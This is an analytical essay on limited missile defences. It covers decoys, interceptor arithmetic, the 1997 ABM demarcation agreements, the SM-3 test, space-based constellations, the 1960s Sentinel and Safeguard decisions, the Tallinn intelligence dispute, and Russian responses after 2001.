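Decoys weaken a limited defence the most. The interceptors in Alaska and California aim at warheads in midcourse, the long coast through space after the engines stop. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright 2026) explains that a cheap, light decoy follows the same path there as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. If the defence cannot tell them apart, it uses four-fifths of its interceptors on decoys.

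Wright believes that any country able to build a long-range missile and a warhead small enough for it, North Korea included, could also build effective decoys or perhaps buy them. Wilkening was less sure. He argued that a rocket is mostly a problem of chemical and mechanical engineering, whereas a good decoy requires knowledge of radar, infrared sensors and signal processing. A new missile state cannot see from the ground how its decoys look in infrared light in space, and if it tests them, the United States may learn more than the state itself does. The objection is serious, but it dates from 2002, when North Korea had no missile that could reach the American mainland. It also shows only that North Korea could not be confident in its decoys, whereas a reliable defence would require the United States to be confident that they would fail.

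If decoys do work, the defence fails at its declared purpose, and the United States has good reason to buy sensors that can tell warheads from decoys. Those sensors would also work against Chinese decoys, unless China's were better. In the table, being able to identify the warheads lowers the North Korean figure from 7.9 to 0.6 and, with 244 interceptors, the Chinese figure from 8.6 to 1.3. The United States could make that improvement without adding interceptors or changing its stated aim.

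Flaws that all the interceptors share are harder to notice in an average hit rate. Four shots at 50% give a 94% chance of success only if they fail for unrelated reasons, and a software error or a bad batch of parts could disable all of them. The third row of the table keeps the average hit rate at 50%, but assumes one chance in five that nothing works and a hit rate of 62.5% otherwise. The chance of stopping all ten North Korean warheads rises from 52% to 66%, but when nothing works, all ten arrive. This possibility is little reassurance to a Chinese planner, because he cannot count on the flaw, and without it 244 interceptors let through, on average, only 0.4 of his 20 warheads.

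The last row describes shoot-look-shoot, in which the defence fires one interceptor, checks whether it hit, and fires again only after a miss. This uses fewer than two interceptors per warhead on average, so 44 interceptors stop as many of the 20 Chinese warheads as 244 fired four at each warhead. Assuming four rounds is optimistic, because midcourse lasts only tens of minutes and the sensors must tell a hit from a near miss, though better sensors would allow more rounds. With two rounds of up to two shots each, about 3.5 of the 20 warheads get through. Against 400 warheads, shoot-look-shoot helps little, because 44 interceptors can hit at most 44 warheads.

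### The speed line of 1997

In the 1990s American and Russian negotiators tried to agree on limits to a system's hardware and tests that would hold it to its purpose. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against strategic missiles, the long-range missiles that the two countries aimed at each other. It left theatre defences, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, almost unrestricted. It forbade giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode", but it defined neither that phrase nor a strategic missile.

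The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains why this became a problem. The 1972 limits covered a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km, so by that standard a defence against any longer-range missile might fall under the treaty. China had since built the CSS-2, a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 km. The United States wanted to develop defences against such missiles without being bound by the treaty's limits.

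Speed offered a way to separate the two classes, because a missile's range depends mainly on its speed when its engines stop. The CSS-2 reached about 5 km/s, while modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 km/s. The United States first proposed that an interceptor should count as strategic only if tests had shown it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 km/s. Russia wanted to count untested capabilities too, and asked for a limit of 3 km/s on the speed of the interceptor itself. A faster interceptor can reach more distant targets and so defend a larger area.

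The Army's main theatre interceptor, with a speed of about 2.8 km/s, would have met the Russian limit. Washington refused the limit largely because it would have ruled out two designs the Navy was considering, with speeds between 4 and 4.8 km/s.

The two governments reached a settlement in September 1997, along with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The *First Agreed Statement* (1997) of the Standing Consultative Commission, the body that handled disputes under the treaty, classed an interceptor no faster than 3 km/s as a theatre weapon if its test targets stayed within 5 km/s and a range of 3,500 km. The *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same target limits to faster interceptors and banned theatre interceptors in space.

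The Congressional Research Service stresses that 3 km/s was not a limit on interceptor speed. Slower interceptors complied automatically if they kept to the test limits. Each government decided for itself whether its faster interceptors complied, though the others could raise objections in the commission.

Russia had also wanted limits on where theatre defences could go and how many there could be, but it received principles instead. In the *Second Agreed Statement*, the parties declared that they would not deploy these systems against each other and that the scale of deployment would match the theatre missiles each of them faced. Clinton and Yeltsin had also stated that March that neither side had plans for interceptors faster than 4.5 km/s at sea, or 5.5 km/s on land or in the air (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997). The parties were to repeat such statements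 every year and could change them at any time. The agreements therefore combined a few binding limits with statements of scope, which covered several of the points on which Washington had refused to be bound.

The test rule was the strongest part. Even if an interceptor could hit a strategic missile, its owner would find it hard to rely on that ability, since no one could know how the interceptor would perform against a target moving at 7 km/s. This helps crisis stability if leaders hesitate to start a war when they would have to depend on an untested defence. It does less for arms race stability, because a rival who plans for the worst will assume that the interceptor works. The Russian negotiators' refusal to accept a standard based on demonstrated ability suggests that they were planning for the worst.

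The agreements never took effect. Clinton had not sent them to the Senate by April 2000, and the United States left the treaty two years later.

### How the SM-3 crossed the line

The Navy programme for which Washington had protected the higher speeds grew into the SM-3, which the Navy intended for regional defence. On 16 November 2020 the destroyer *John Finn* fired the newest version, the Block IIA, and destroyed a target built to resemble an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), according to the Missile Defense Agency's *U.S. conducts successful SM-3 Block IIA intercept test against ICBM target* (2020). The 1997 rule would have forbidden this test. CSIS's *US Completes SM-3 IIA Against ICBM-class Target* reports that Congress had required the test to take place by the end of 2020.

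Burgess (2020), in *MDA Admiral*, describes the test as a developmental one of whether the missile could intercept its target at all, and reports that the interceptor had to overcome drift in the tracking of that target. But Lockheed Martin, which makes the ship's combat system, announced that the ability could go to all suitably equipped ships and to the land-based sites "at any moment", according to Space War's *Navy intercepts destroys ICBM during missile test in Hawaii*.

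That was a sales claim, and one hit in one attempt is consistent with a true hit rate as low as 5%. As Krivolapov noted, the target also carried no decoys. Still, the test disproved the part of the earlier American assurances that rested on the interceptor's speed. Officials could then argue only that the SM-3 was unlikely to succeed often or would be in the wrong place.

Sankaran expects that the United States could soon have as many as 50 ships equipped for missile defence. If each ship reserved four SM-3s for defending the homeland, together they would supply the 200 extra interceptors in the worked example. He adds that the new radar going on to some of these ships is almost 100 times as sensitive as its predecessor. A radar's range grows with the fourth root of its sensitivity, so the new one can track the same object about three times as far away.

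A deeper weakness of the 1997 line was that it could separate defences by purpose only while the states Washington feared had slower missiles than Russia. North Korea then built ICBMs that flew at about the same speed as Russia's, so an interceptor good enough to use against them was also fast enough to use against Russia's.

### Fixed sites in Europe and Asia

In some places, geography can still keep a defence against regional missiles from stopping strategic ones. The United States planned sites for SM-3 interceptors in Romania and Poland to defend Europe against Iranian missiles. The shortest route from Russia to North America crosses the Arctic, and most Russian ICBMs would start well to the east of these sites and fly north, away from them. A warhead begins its coast at about 7 km/s. An interceptor chasing it at 4.5 km/s, the highest speed in the 1997 assurance for missiles at sea, falls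 another 2.5 km behind every second, so it has to start ahead of the warhead to have any chance of hitting it.

Most Russian ICBM paths are therefore out of reach, though missiles fired from the far west of Russia at the American east coast would pass closest to the Polish site. Sankaran's 2015 study for the RAND Corporation, which his later article cites, reached a reassuring conclusion, and its subtitle describes the system as "Defending against Iranian Threats without Diluting the Russian Deterrent".

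Lockheed's claim does not change this geometry, since new software would not move the Polish site. But the same interceptor, the SM-3, can also be deployed at sea, and off the American coast it would meet incoming warheads head-on instead of chasing them. The limit on the European sites therefore comes from their location and does not apply to the SM-3 itself, which is limited only by where the Navy sends its ships. A rival can check the location of the sites on a map once, but would have to keep checking where the ships are.

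China has complained that American regional defences in Asia exceed what North Korea's missiles justify, and that it may need more nuclear weapons in response. *Missile Defenses and Strategic Stability in Asia: Evidence from Simulations* (2020) tested that complaint by simulating missile attacks. It found that the deployments at the time were necessary for defence against North Korea, proportional to the threat, and unable to significantly change the nuclear balance between the United States and China. The article therefore seeks the source of China's concern in more subjective aspects of national security.

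These results answer the complaint about what was deployed in 2020 but provide little evidence about expansion. The ICBM-class test took place six months after the article appeared.

*Simulation analysis on the effectiveness of missile defense* compares opponents instead of regions. It finds that a defence is least likely to be effective enough for deterrence against a great power, and more likely to be so against a newly nuclear-armed state. It predicts no arms race in either case. The finding on effectiveness agrees with the worked example if "great power" means a state with many surviving warheads. A great power with only 20 left would be in nearly the same position as a newly nuclear-armed state.

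### Interceptors in orbit

Boost-phase interceptors near North Korea can be too short-ranged to reach missiles launched from the Russian and Chinese interior, as Glaser and Fetter pointed out. Wilkening estimated a reach of 450 to 600 km for interceptors carried by aircraft and at most about 1,000 km for large ground-based ones. For the same reason, such a defence cannot stop an accidental launch from Russia or China, although stopping one was also among Washington's declared aims.

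A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth while the Earth turns beneath it, so it passes over every country in a band of latitudes that depends on the tilt of its orbit. Wright examines Brilliant Swarms, a proposal from the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for about 2,000 small satellites that would act as both sensors and interceptors. The first version would place 100 satellites, in groups of five, in each of 20 nearly polar orbits.

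To cover mobile missiles anywhere in Iran or China, the constellation must leave no gaps above about 25° of latitude, so it also covers all of Russia and North Korea. Wilkening mentions proposals for less tilted orbits, which could leave most of Russia uncovered. But any constellation that covers North Korea would also cover China's large silo fields, because North Korea's missiles and those fields both lie near 40°.

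Interceptor speed does not limit a defence to its declared target either. Russian solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes, and Wright notes that North Korea's new Hwasong-18 appears to burn for slightly less. Interceptors fast enough for the North Korean missile would therefore also be fast enough for the Russian ones.

It is doubtful that the interceptors can be fast enough. A typical solid-fuel missile burns for 180 seconds, of which the defence needs 30 to detect it and 15 to work out its course. Wright allows another 30 for a decision and requires a hit 5 seconds before the engines stop, which leaves 100 seconds for the interceptor's flight. In the first version of the constellation, an interceptor might have to cover 955 km in that time, but even if it accelerated at 15 times the force of gravity throughout, it would cover only about 735 km. Interception becomes possible if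 no time is allowed for a decision, but each satellite would then weigh nearly 20 tonnes, compared with the 40 to 80 kg that Booz Allen proposed.

Spacing the same 2,000 satellites evenly brings them closer together, so each has to reach only about 510 km. They would still weigh about 2.5 tonnes each, and over most of the sky only one or two could reach a given missile. Putting five satellites at each position would take 10,000. With 240-kg satellites, which have a shorter reach, covering the area without gaps would take about 14,000, and over most of it they could engage only one missile at a time.

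A rival can overwhelm a space-based defence by firing many missiles together in a salvo, because only a few satellites are near a particular launch site at any moment, however many are in orbit. Suppose the groups of five interceptors worked as advertised, each interceptor having a 50% chance of a hit. If China fired its 20 surviving missiles at once from one area when only one group was in reach, the five interceptors would stop two or three missiles and 17 or 18 would get past.

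The limit protects a rival much less if its launches are spread out in distance or time. Based on the spacing of the orbits, an estimated 25 of the 2,000 interceptors would be over China at any moment, and about 75 over Russia. Twenty mobile launchers spread across China might therefore face 20 interceptors instead of five, and only about 10 missiles would get past. If they fired one by one, with enough time between launches for fresh satellites to arrive, five interceptors could target each missile, and an average of only 0.6 of the 20 missiles would get past.

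A limit on salvo size thus preserves a state's ability to retaliate if it can still fire many missiles together from one place. But missiles concentrated in silos are the easiest to destroy in a first strike, and those most likely to survive are scattered on trucks, perhaps with broken communications. China could coordinate its launches in advance, or shoot down some of the satellites first with cheap short-range missiles, as Wright points out. Both would require practice and a decision early in a crisis, which would be bad for strategic stability.

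A cap on satellites would be fairly easy to monitor, since Wright thinks any state able to build a long-range missile could track them. The owner's ability to exceed the cap quickly is a harder problem. Booz Allen expected its satellites to last four or five years, so keeping 2,000 in orbit would mean building and launching 400 to 500 every year. A country with the factories and rockets to do that could double the constellation in about four or five years by launching an equal number of additional satellites alongside the replacements.

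## Archives on the limited defences of the 1960s

The United States first announced a limited missile defence in September 1967, saying it was meant to counter China rather than the Soviet Union. The government has since declassified many of the papers behind that announcement, so historians can compare what officials said in public with what they told each other.

### One system, five purposes

The Army had developed the system, then called Nike-X, to protect cities from Soviet missiles. It had two nuclear-armed interceptors. Spartan could destroy warheads in space more than 700 km away, and the short-range Sprint was for those that got past. By late 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to build the system, and Congress had voted money to prepare for production.

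The top-secret *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* listed five purposes a missile defence might serve: protecting cities from China, protecting American missiles in their silos from a Soviet attack, stopping an accidental launch, discouraging blackmail with one or a few missiles, and protecting cities from a heavy Soviet attack. Robert McNamara opposed the last because he expected Moscow to add missiles until it could retaliate as before. He recommended a "light" system "specifically and exclusively designed" for the other four.

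Even this private definition of a limited system included a purpose directed at the Soviet Union, which was to protect Minuteman, the main American silo-based missile. McNamara also calculated how well the light system would protect American cities. The table gives his estimates of American deaths, in millions, if Moscow did not react to the deployment.

| Attack | No defence | Light defence |
|---|---|---|
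| China strikes with a force of 25 missiles | 5 | 0 |
| China strikes with a force of 75 missiles | 10 | 1 |
| The Soviet Union strikes first, 1974 | 100 | 85 |
| The Soviet Union retaliates after an American first strike, 1974 | 80 | 65 |

He called the reduction in deaths from a Soviet attack a by-product that Moscow could cancel at low cost. The last row mattered most to Soviet planners. Retaliation that killed 65 million people would surely still have deterred Washington, so the system was limited at its planned size.

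But the light system would also have given the United States a start on something larger. It included five long-range search radars and 480 Spartan interceptors. The two heavier plans that McNamara examined needed only one more of these radars, though they also needed other large radars and had 1,200 Spartans. He estimated that the smaller of the heavier plans would cut deaths from Soviet retaliation in 1976 from 80 million to 15 million if Moscow did nothing, but only to 75 million if Moscow added 200 mobile missiles.

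The cost of such a response depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten. For every dollar the United States spent on defence, they would have to spend 25 cents if they thought 22 million deaths were enough, or about $1.67 if they insisted on 66 million.

In the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to a US Decision to Deploy ABM Defenses* (1966), Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted American intelligence estimates, predicted that Soviet leaders would "certainly" not believe that any American system was only for use against China, because they would expect a small deployment to grow. He thought the decision to deploy at all would matter far more to them than the announced size. He still expected a milder military response to a small system. Soviet leaders might even accept one that protected only missile silos, since it would leave their own ability to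 retaliate intact.

The administration therefore had a warning, nine months before it announced the system, that the Soviet Union would not believe its claim of a limited purpose. Kent expected Soviet planners to respond to the system's size and likely growth, as they would if the administration could make that claim just as easily whether or not it was true.

### The announcement and the option to expand

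On 2 August, national security adviser Walt Rostow (1967) reported in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that McNamara was drafting a speech to announce a thin, China-oriented system. He added that it would also protect Minuteman "to a significant degree" against Soviet attack, which he assumed the president knew. Rostow saw "no reason for panic" about China, whose leaders talked aggressively but acted with caution. He expected American retaliatory power to deter them.

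McNamara gave the speech in San Francisco on 18 September. According to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he argued that a heavy defence would drive the Soviet Union to build more missiles, announced the thin one, and insisted that an agreement with Moscow was still just as urgent. *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial published the next day, quoted his warning that "pressures will develop to expand it into a heavy Soviet-oriented ABM system". He had predicted such pressure in his memorandum on the heavier plans, expecting undefended cities to complain that their taxes were protecting New York and Washington.

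The editorial writer noted that McNamara had told the Senate in January that a decision on China could wait, and had offered no new evidence of a Chinese threat since. Time's *The ABM* later concluded that Johnson had acted at least as much for domestic political reasons, and repeated a joke that the system defended the country against Republicans. Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, also looks for the explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. Halperin had seen some of this himself as a Pentagon official, so he is well informed but not neutral.

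In the speech, McNamara openly called the protection of Minuteman a "concurrent benefit". Halperin records that McNamara soon afterwards told readers of *Life* magazine that this protection would definitely go ahead, and then, after a meeting with NATO allies, said he had made no decision. So allies and rivals could hear three versions of the system's scope within a short time.

The plan itself allowed for expansion. In its annual report for fiscal year 1968, the Department of Defense (1971) described the system, by then called Sentinel, as 15 to 20 batteries costing over $5 billion, "with an option to expand the system" against a Soviet threat to American ICBMs. The Department of Defense's *SENTINEL Deployment* (1969), an internal memorandum, lists the protection of Minuteman among the reasons for the original decision, after insurance against China. Because the option covered silos and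 not cities, it was narrower than the expansion McNamara had warned about.

### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Richard Nixon's officials reopened the question within weeks of taking office. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, circulated a paper on "missile defense alternatives", *Amendments to FY 1970 Defense Budget* (1969). In *Modified Sentinel System* (1969), Henry Kissinger, the new national security adviser, gave Nixon options that included a defence of cities against the Soviet Union and an area defence against China.

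Nixon chose Safeguard, with 12 planned sites. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, describes its purposes as stopping accidental Soviet launches and a small Chinese attack, and protecting some missile fields. The first two sites, in North Dakota and Montana, were to protect Minuteman missiles. After about eighteen months, Sentinel's declared priority had given way to the defence of Minuteman, which had been an optional extra in 1967.

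If Kent was right, Moscow should have found this change fairly reassuring. But Kissinger's private advice gave it a reason to worry. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest" because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought the size of that retaliation would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis. Kissinger was commenting on a study of possible treaties, not describing Safeguard's mission, but at least one of Safeguard's chief sponsors saw value in the effect that Soviet planners feared.

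McNamara was at least partly right about the pressure to expand. Time reported that supporters of a full network had always viewed Sentinel as a first step. But he did not foresee how strong the opposition would be. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over Safeguard, and the vice-president broke the tie. Burr attributes the weak support to worries about the arms race, the influence of the defence industry and the system's technical problems. Congress never funded all 12 sites.

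### What Moscow and Beijing made of it

Soviet officials told foreigners little about their views on a defence against China. When the British foreign secretary asked in February 1967 for a mutual halt to missile defences, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that Moscow had not made a final decision, according to a British record from the National Security Archive (1967). In June, at a summit in New Jersey, McNamara explained to Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

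In August, six weeks before the speech, an American wrote from Moscow to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, about a talk with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington. In the letter, also from the National Security Archive (1967), he said he was surprised that Kosygin still thought the United States wanted to limit only defences, not offensive weapons. He had wondered aloud to Dobrynin whether China affected Soviet thinking.

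Afterwards the British Foreign Office feared "dangerous repercussions", and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported speculation in London that Leonid Brezhnev and Soviet commanders would press for more arms. Yet in November the Soviet scientist Millionshchikov agreed to discuss missile defence with American academics. A covering note from the National Security Council (1967) called this "a sign of interest" but also a possible "fishing expedition".

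None of these papers records what Soviet leaders said to one another about Sentinel. Their missile programme is weak evidence of how they reacted, because it was already accelerating before the United States announced the system. Kent had written in advance that Washington would "probably never know the precise nature and extent" of any Soviet response. He expected Moscow to develop some new weapons, including missiles with several warheads, whatever the United States did.

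The evidence on China's reaction comes from later writing. IEER's *A Chinese Perspective on National Missile Defense* describes Sentinel as a programme against China's "nascent" nuclear force, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability* cites the 1960s justification in its account of China's long-standing concern about missile defence. The University of Toronto's *ABM Deployment Vis à Vis China* shows that Canadian officials worried at the time about how Beijing would respond. These sources cannot establish what Chinese leaders concluded in 1967, but the announcement could hardly have reassured them, since it named China rather than the Soviet Union as the enemy.

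### Tallinn and the case for multiple warheads

American planners faced the same problem in reverse. In July 1964 a reconnaissance satellite photographed two missile sites of an unfamiliar pattern, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia. Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* traces the resulting dispute through declassified intelligence estimates. The account began as a university paper, but McNamara's memorandum confirms much of the uncertainty it describes.

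Satellites could show roads and launch positions, but the missiles had not yet arrived. At first the CIA thought the Tallinn sites were probably for missile defence. By late 1965 it had moved towards air defence, while the Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency still favoured missile defence. In 1967 CIA analysts realised that a shadow in an earlier photograph had misled them and that the missile had wings, which are useful only in the atmosphere. They also found no sign of storage for the nuclear warheads that most analysts thought a missile defence would need. By 1971 no agency formally disagreed that Tallinn was an air-defence system, and later evidence bore this out.

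One argument for the mistaken view was that the system made little sense as an air defence. McNamara explained that it would work best against fast, high-flying bombers such as the B-70 and would be useless against low-flying B-52s. The United States had cancelled the B-70, so some analysts concluded that the Soviets must have meant the system to stop missiles. Manteuffel suggests instead that the Soviets had designed it years earlier, when the B-70 was a serious prospect. A rival's weapon may look suspicious because the threat it was designed to meet has since disappeared.

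The agencies also had interests at stake. A CIA officer noted in an internal memorandum that the Army, which would run any American missile defence, took the Soviet one seriously. The Air Force, whose missiles would have to get past it, took the most alarmed position. The Navy's submarines could fire from directions the Tallinn sites did not face, and its intelligence chief dismissed the danger in one sentence.

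Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send warheads to several targets. They were a simple response to a defence of uncertain quality, because the attacker could launch more warheads than the defender had interceptors.

Tallinn made the need for more warheads look urgent. Manteuffel counts more than 100 sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, or at least 1,800 launchers in all. McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, gave the main American missile force as 1,000 Minuteman and 656 submarine launchers. If each American missile carried only one warhead and every Tallinn launcher could stop one, the defence could in principle stop all the warheads. For 1976, McNamara forecast 6,931 warheads on 1,683 missiles, or about four per missile.

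According to Manteuffel, the government decided in November 1964 to deploy MIRVs, four months after the satellite pictures. A few weeks later, an intelligence estimate called any judgement on Tallinn's purpose "premature". McNamara confirmed the link to missile defence in his 1966 memorandum. He wrote that a year earlier he had proposed multiple warheads for Minuteman and faster work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile, as a hedge against a "higher-than-expected" Soviet threat, meaning a nationwide missile defence combined with accurate MIRVs.

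In one version of that threat, the Soviet Union would have 7,200 interceptors by 1974, and a Soviet strike would leave only 90 Minuteman missiles. McNamara acknowledged that both the offensive and defensive parts exceeded the latest intelligence projections. The Soviet Union eventually built 64 interceptor launchers around Moscow.

This worst-case planning was official policy. Sankaran quotes McNamara telling reporters in April 1967 that it did not make "much difference what the evidence indicates", because planners had to assume that even a limited Soviet defence could become a highly capable one. A purely verbal Soviet assurance about Tallinn would have made little difference to planners who assumed this. McNamara was cautious because he expected at most two years between the first signs of Soviet MIRV development and deployment, too little time to start a new American programme from scratch.

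The hedge went well beyond its purpose. Two of McNamara's former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, whom Sankaran cites, wrote that the United States could eventually destroy half the Soviet population, although the Pentagon had judged a fifth sufficient for deterrence. In May 1969 an official summarised a similar argument in *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969). It held that existing and planned American forces could overwhelm a far larger defence than intelligence agencies expected, so there was little need to learn more about the Soviet one.

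*Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (Unredacted, 2017) reports that in the late 1960s Strategic Air Command assigned more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the ICBM force, to strike Soviet anti-missile defences.

The United States had reasons besides Tallinn to build MIRVs. They would provide more warheads for the money, although many officers at first disliked them because they feared that the government would buy fewer missiles. The Air Force stood to gain a large programme in Minuteman III, which cost about $12 billion. Kissinger opposed a ban on MIRVs in 1969 because he thought a country that had lost many missiles to a first strike would want several warheads on each one that survived.

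The timing also suggests that Tallinn did more to start the MIRV programme than to sustain it. By October 1968 even the Army and the Air Force accepted that the system was mainly for use against aircraft and certain shorter-range missiles. The United States had flight-tested its first MIRVs that August, however, and deployed them from 1970. A mistaken reading of a defensive system had therefore helped to produce weapons that were deployed even after the mistake was recognised. Missiles with several warheads also made more tempting targets, and the two governments were still trying to reduce that danger in 1990.

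### How the ABM Treaty made limits checkable

The ABM Treaty of 1972 replaced promises about the purpose of a defence with limits on where the United States and the Soviet Union could put it and how large it could be. Each country could have one site around its capital and one at an ICBM field, with no more than 100 interceptors at either. A protocol in 1974 reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept the one near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

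The ABM Treaty banned a missile defence of national territory, whoever the enemy was, so Sentinel would have broken it even if American officials had meant it only as a defence against China. Each country could still defend its capital or some of its missiles, and its rival could check the location and count the launchers in satellite photographs. The two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide their defences from them.

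The treaty also limited expansion by prohibiting missile defences at sea, in the air and in space, and by restricting large radars. It banned giving other systems, including air-defence missiles, the ability to stop strategic missiles. Negotiators later struggled to apply this ban to theatre defences.

These rules addressed the problem Tallinn had posed. Photographs could not prove what a missile under a roof could do, and Manteuffel notes that the Soviets could schedule tests for times when no satellite was overhead. The ban on upgrading air defences was therefore harder to check than the limit on sites. But American intelligence had concluded in 1966 that even a Tallinn missile with some ability against warheads could defend a large area only if it received data from the biggest Soviet radars. Those radars were hard to hide, so limiting them restricted the missiles without anyone having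 to settle the missiles' purpose. A Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk later tested this part of the treaty.

The negotiators reached these terms indirectly. In January 1970 Kissinger advised Nixon that Moscow probably wanted a limited defence against third countries, and Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on." That April the United States offered to confine defences to the two capitals. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get money for Safeguard. Instead the Soviet delegation showed interest, and American officials worried that Congress would find out.

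Washington then asked for sites at missile fields, though Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for them. It readily accepted a Soviet proposal to ban national defences outright. The treaty therefore prohibited a thin national defence, although the White House had guessed that the Soviets would prefer one and its own sponsorship of Safeguard had suggested that it favoured one too.

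### Were the defences worth more as bargaining assets?

Some Americans valued Sentinel from the start as something to trade in negotiations. In 1967 an expert at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Time magazine for its article *The Missing Card* that the United States had lacked a card to play in negotiations and now had one. Nixon and Kissinger made the same argument for Safeguard. Burr finds that the argument generally persuaded Congress, and that Nixon and Kissinger knew the Soviets were worried about the American programme. The arms talks opened in November 1969, three months after the Senate vote on Safeguard.

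However, Moscow was willing to discuss missile defence before Washington had decided to deploy any. In March 1967 the American ambassador to NATO told the allies that the Soviet Union had agreed to explore the issue (Cleveland, *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*, 1967). The Soviets also had their own reasons to lose interest in missile defence. By August 1970 CIA analysts thought that Moscow had cut back its own system, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could defeat it.

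Safeguard was also losing value as a bargaining chip. By 1971, in Burr's account, Congress had made a nationwide system unattainable, so Nixon was offering to give up much that he could not have built anyway. In return, he had wanted Soviet concessions on offensive missiles. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but left both countries free to add warheads to them.

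The American programme probably gave Moscow an extra reason to negotiate and affected the timing. Technical doubts and Congress's refusal to pay probably did more to make the limits so low. Even Soviet records might not settle how much each factor mattered, since leaders who want an agreement for several reasons rarely rank them.

If Safeguard did help the United States in negotiations, it was because Soviet leaders feared what it might become. If they had believed it would never do more than stop a few Chinese or accidental missiles, they would have had little reason to make concessions to have it removed. Nixon therefore could not fully convince them that the system's purpose was limited and also get its full value in bargaining.

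## Russian and Chinese responses since 2001

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June, ending the treaty after thirty years. His administration wanted to build the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the interceptors now in Alaska and California, and the treaty banned any defence of the whole country. After the withdrawal, American officials could no longer cite a binding limit when they told Moscow and Beijing that the system was small and not directed at them.

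Congress and the Pentagon described the system's purpose differently. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 called for a defence against "limited ballistic missile attack", which restricted the size of the attack but not the attacker, so it would have covered an attack with a few Russian missiles. In July 2001 Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, gave the Senate a narrower account. According to Sankaran, he argued that the threat of retaliation might not deter a ruler such as Saddam Hussein, that Russia was no longer an adversary, and that the planned system would not affect Russia's deterrent. He said China would go on modernising its nuclear forces "whether or not we build missile defenses".

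Putin's first reaction to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was mild. He called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to cut their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it no longer felt bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia gave up nothing by this, because START II had never entered into force. The declaration left Russia free to put more warheads on each missile, an obvious answer to interceptors. But this is also the cheapest way for a poor country to maintain its number of warheads, so Russia would have had a reason to do it in 2002 even if the ABM Treaty had survived.

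### The European sites and the demand for a legal guarantee

The Obama administration gave firmer assurances, promising in its 2010 reviews of missile defence and nuclear policy that American defences would not alter the nuclear balance with Russia or China. In the preamble to New START, signed the same year, the United States and Russia recognised that offensive and defensive arms affect each other. But the administration was also preparing to put SM-3 interceptors in Romania and Poland. In 2011 Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, warned that without an agreement on the scale and scope of American defences a "new arms race will begin".

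Russia wanted legally binding "military-technical" guarantees, but according to Sankaran, American officials answered that a political commitment was enough. In signalling models, the guarantees Russia wanted would count as a costly signal and the American offer as cheap talk.

The refusal is weak evidence of American aims, however. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members opposed any limit on missile defence, and nobody knew how many missiles Iran would build. An administration that cared only about Iran would probably have refused too. Russian leaders had reasons to make the demand even if the interceptors did not worry them. They disliked American bases in former Warsaw Pact countries, and demanding a guarantee that Washington could not give let them blame Washington for the quarrel.

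In March 2013 the administration cancelled the SM-3 IIB, a faster interceptor planned for the European sites and the part of the plan most likely to have had some ability against Russian long-range missiles. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that the cancellation was no concession and that Russia's objections remained, which suggests that interceptor speed was not Moscow's main worry. He had some grounds for his response. Washington had not presented the decision as a gesture to Russia, and it announced at the same time that it would add 14 interceptors in Alaska, raising the planned total from 30 to 44. Because Washington had cancelled the SM-3 IIB for its own reasons, Russia also had little reason to think the decision would last. Three years later, Sankaran notes, supporters of missile defence in Congress were again asking about an improved SM-3.

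### Russia's new weapons

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented several unusual nuclear weapons to the Russian parliament and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Avangard is a glider that a large rocket releases at very high speed. It then manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere, below where midcourse interceptors work. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could in principle fly round a defence, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could intercept. Sankaran writes that the operating principles of such weapons "seem explicitly designed" to defeat American homeland defences.

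That is convincing for these three weapons, but much less so for two others on his list, the air-launched Kinzhal and the Tsirkon cruise missile, which have too short a range to hit the American mainland from Russia. They are useful against ships, bases and regional defences, and Russia has fired Kinzhals with conventional warheads at Ukraine.

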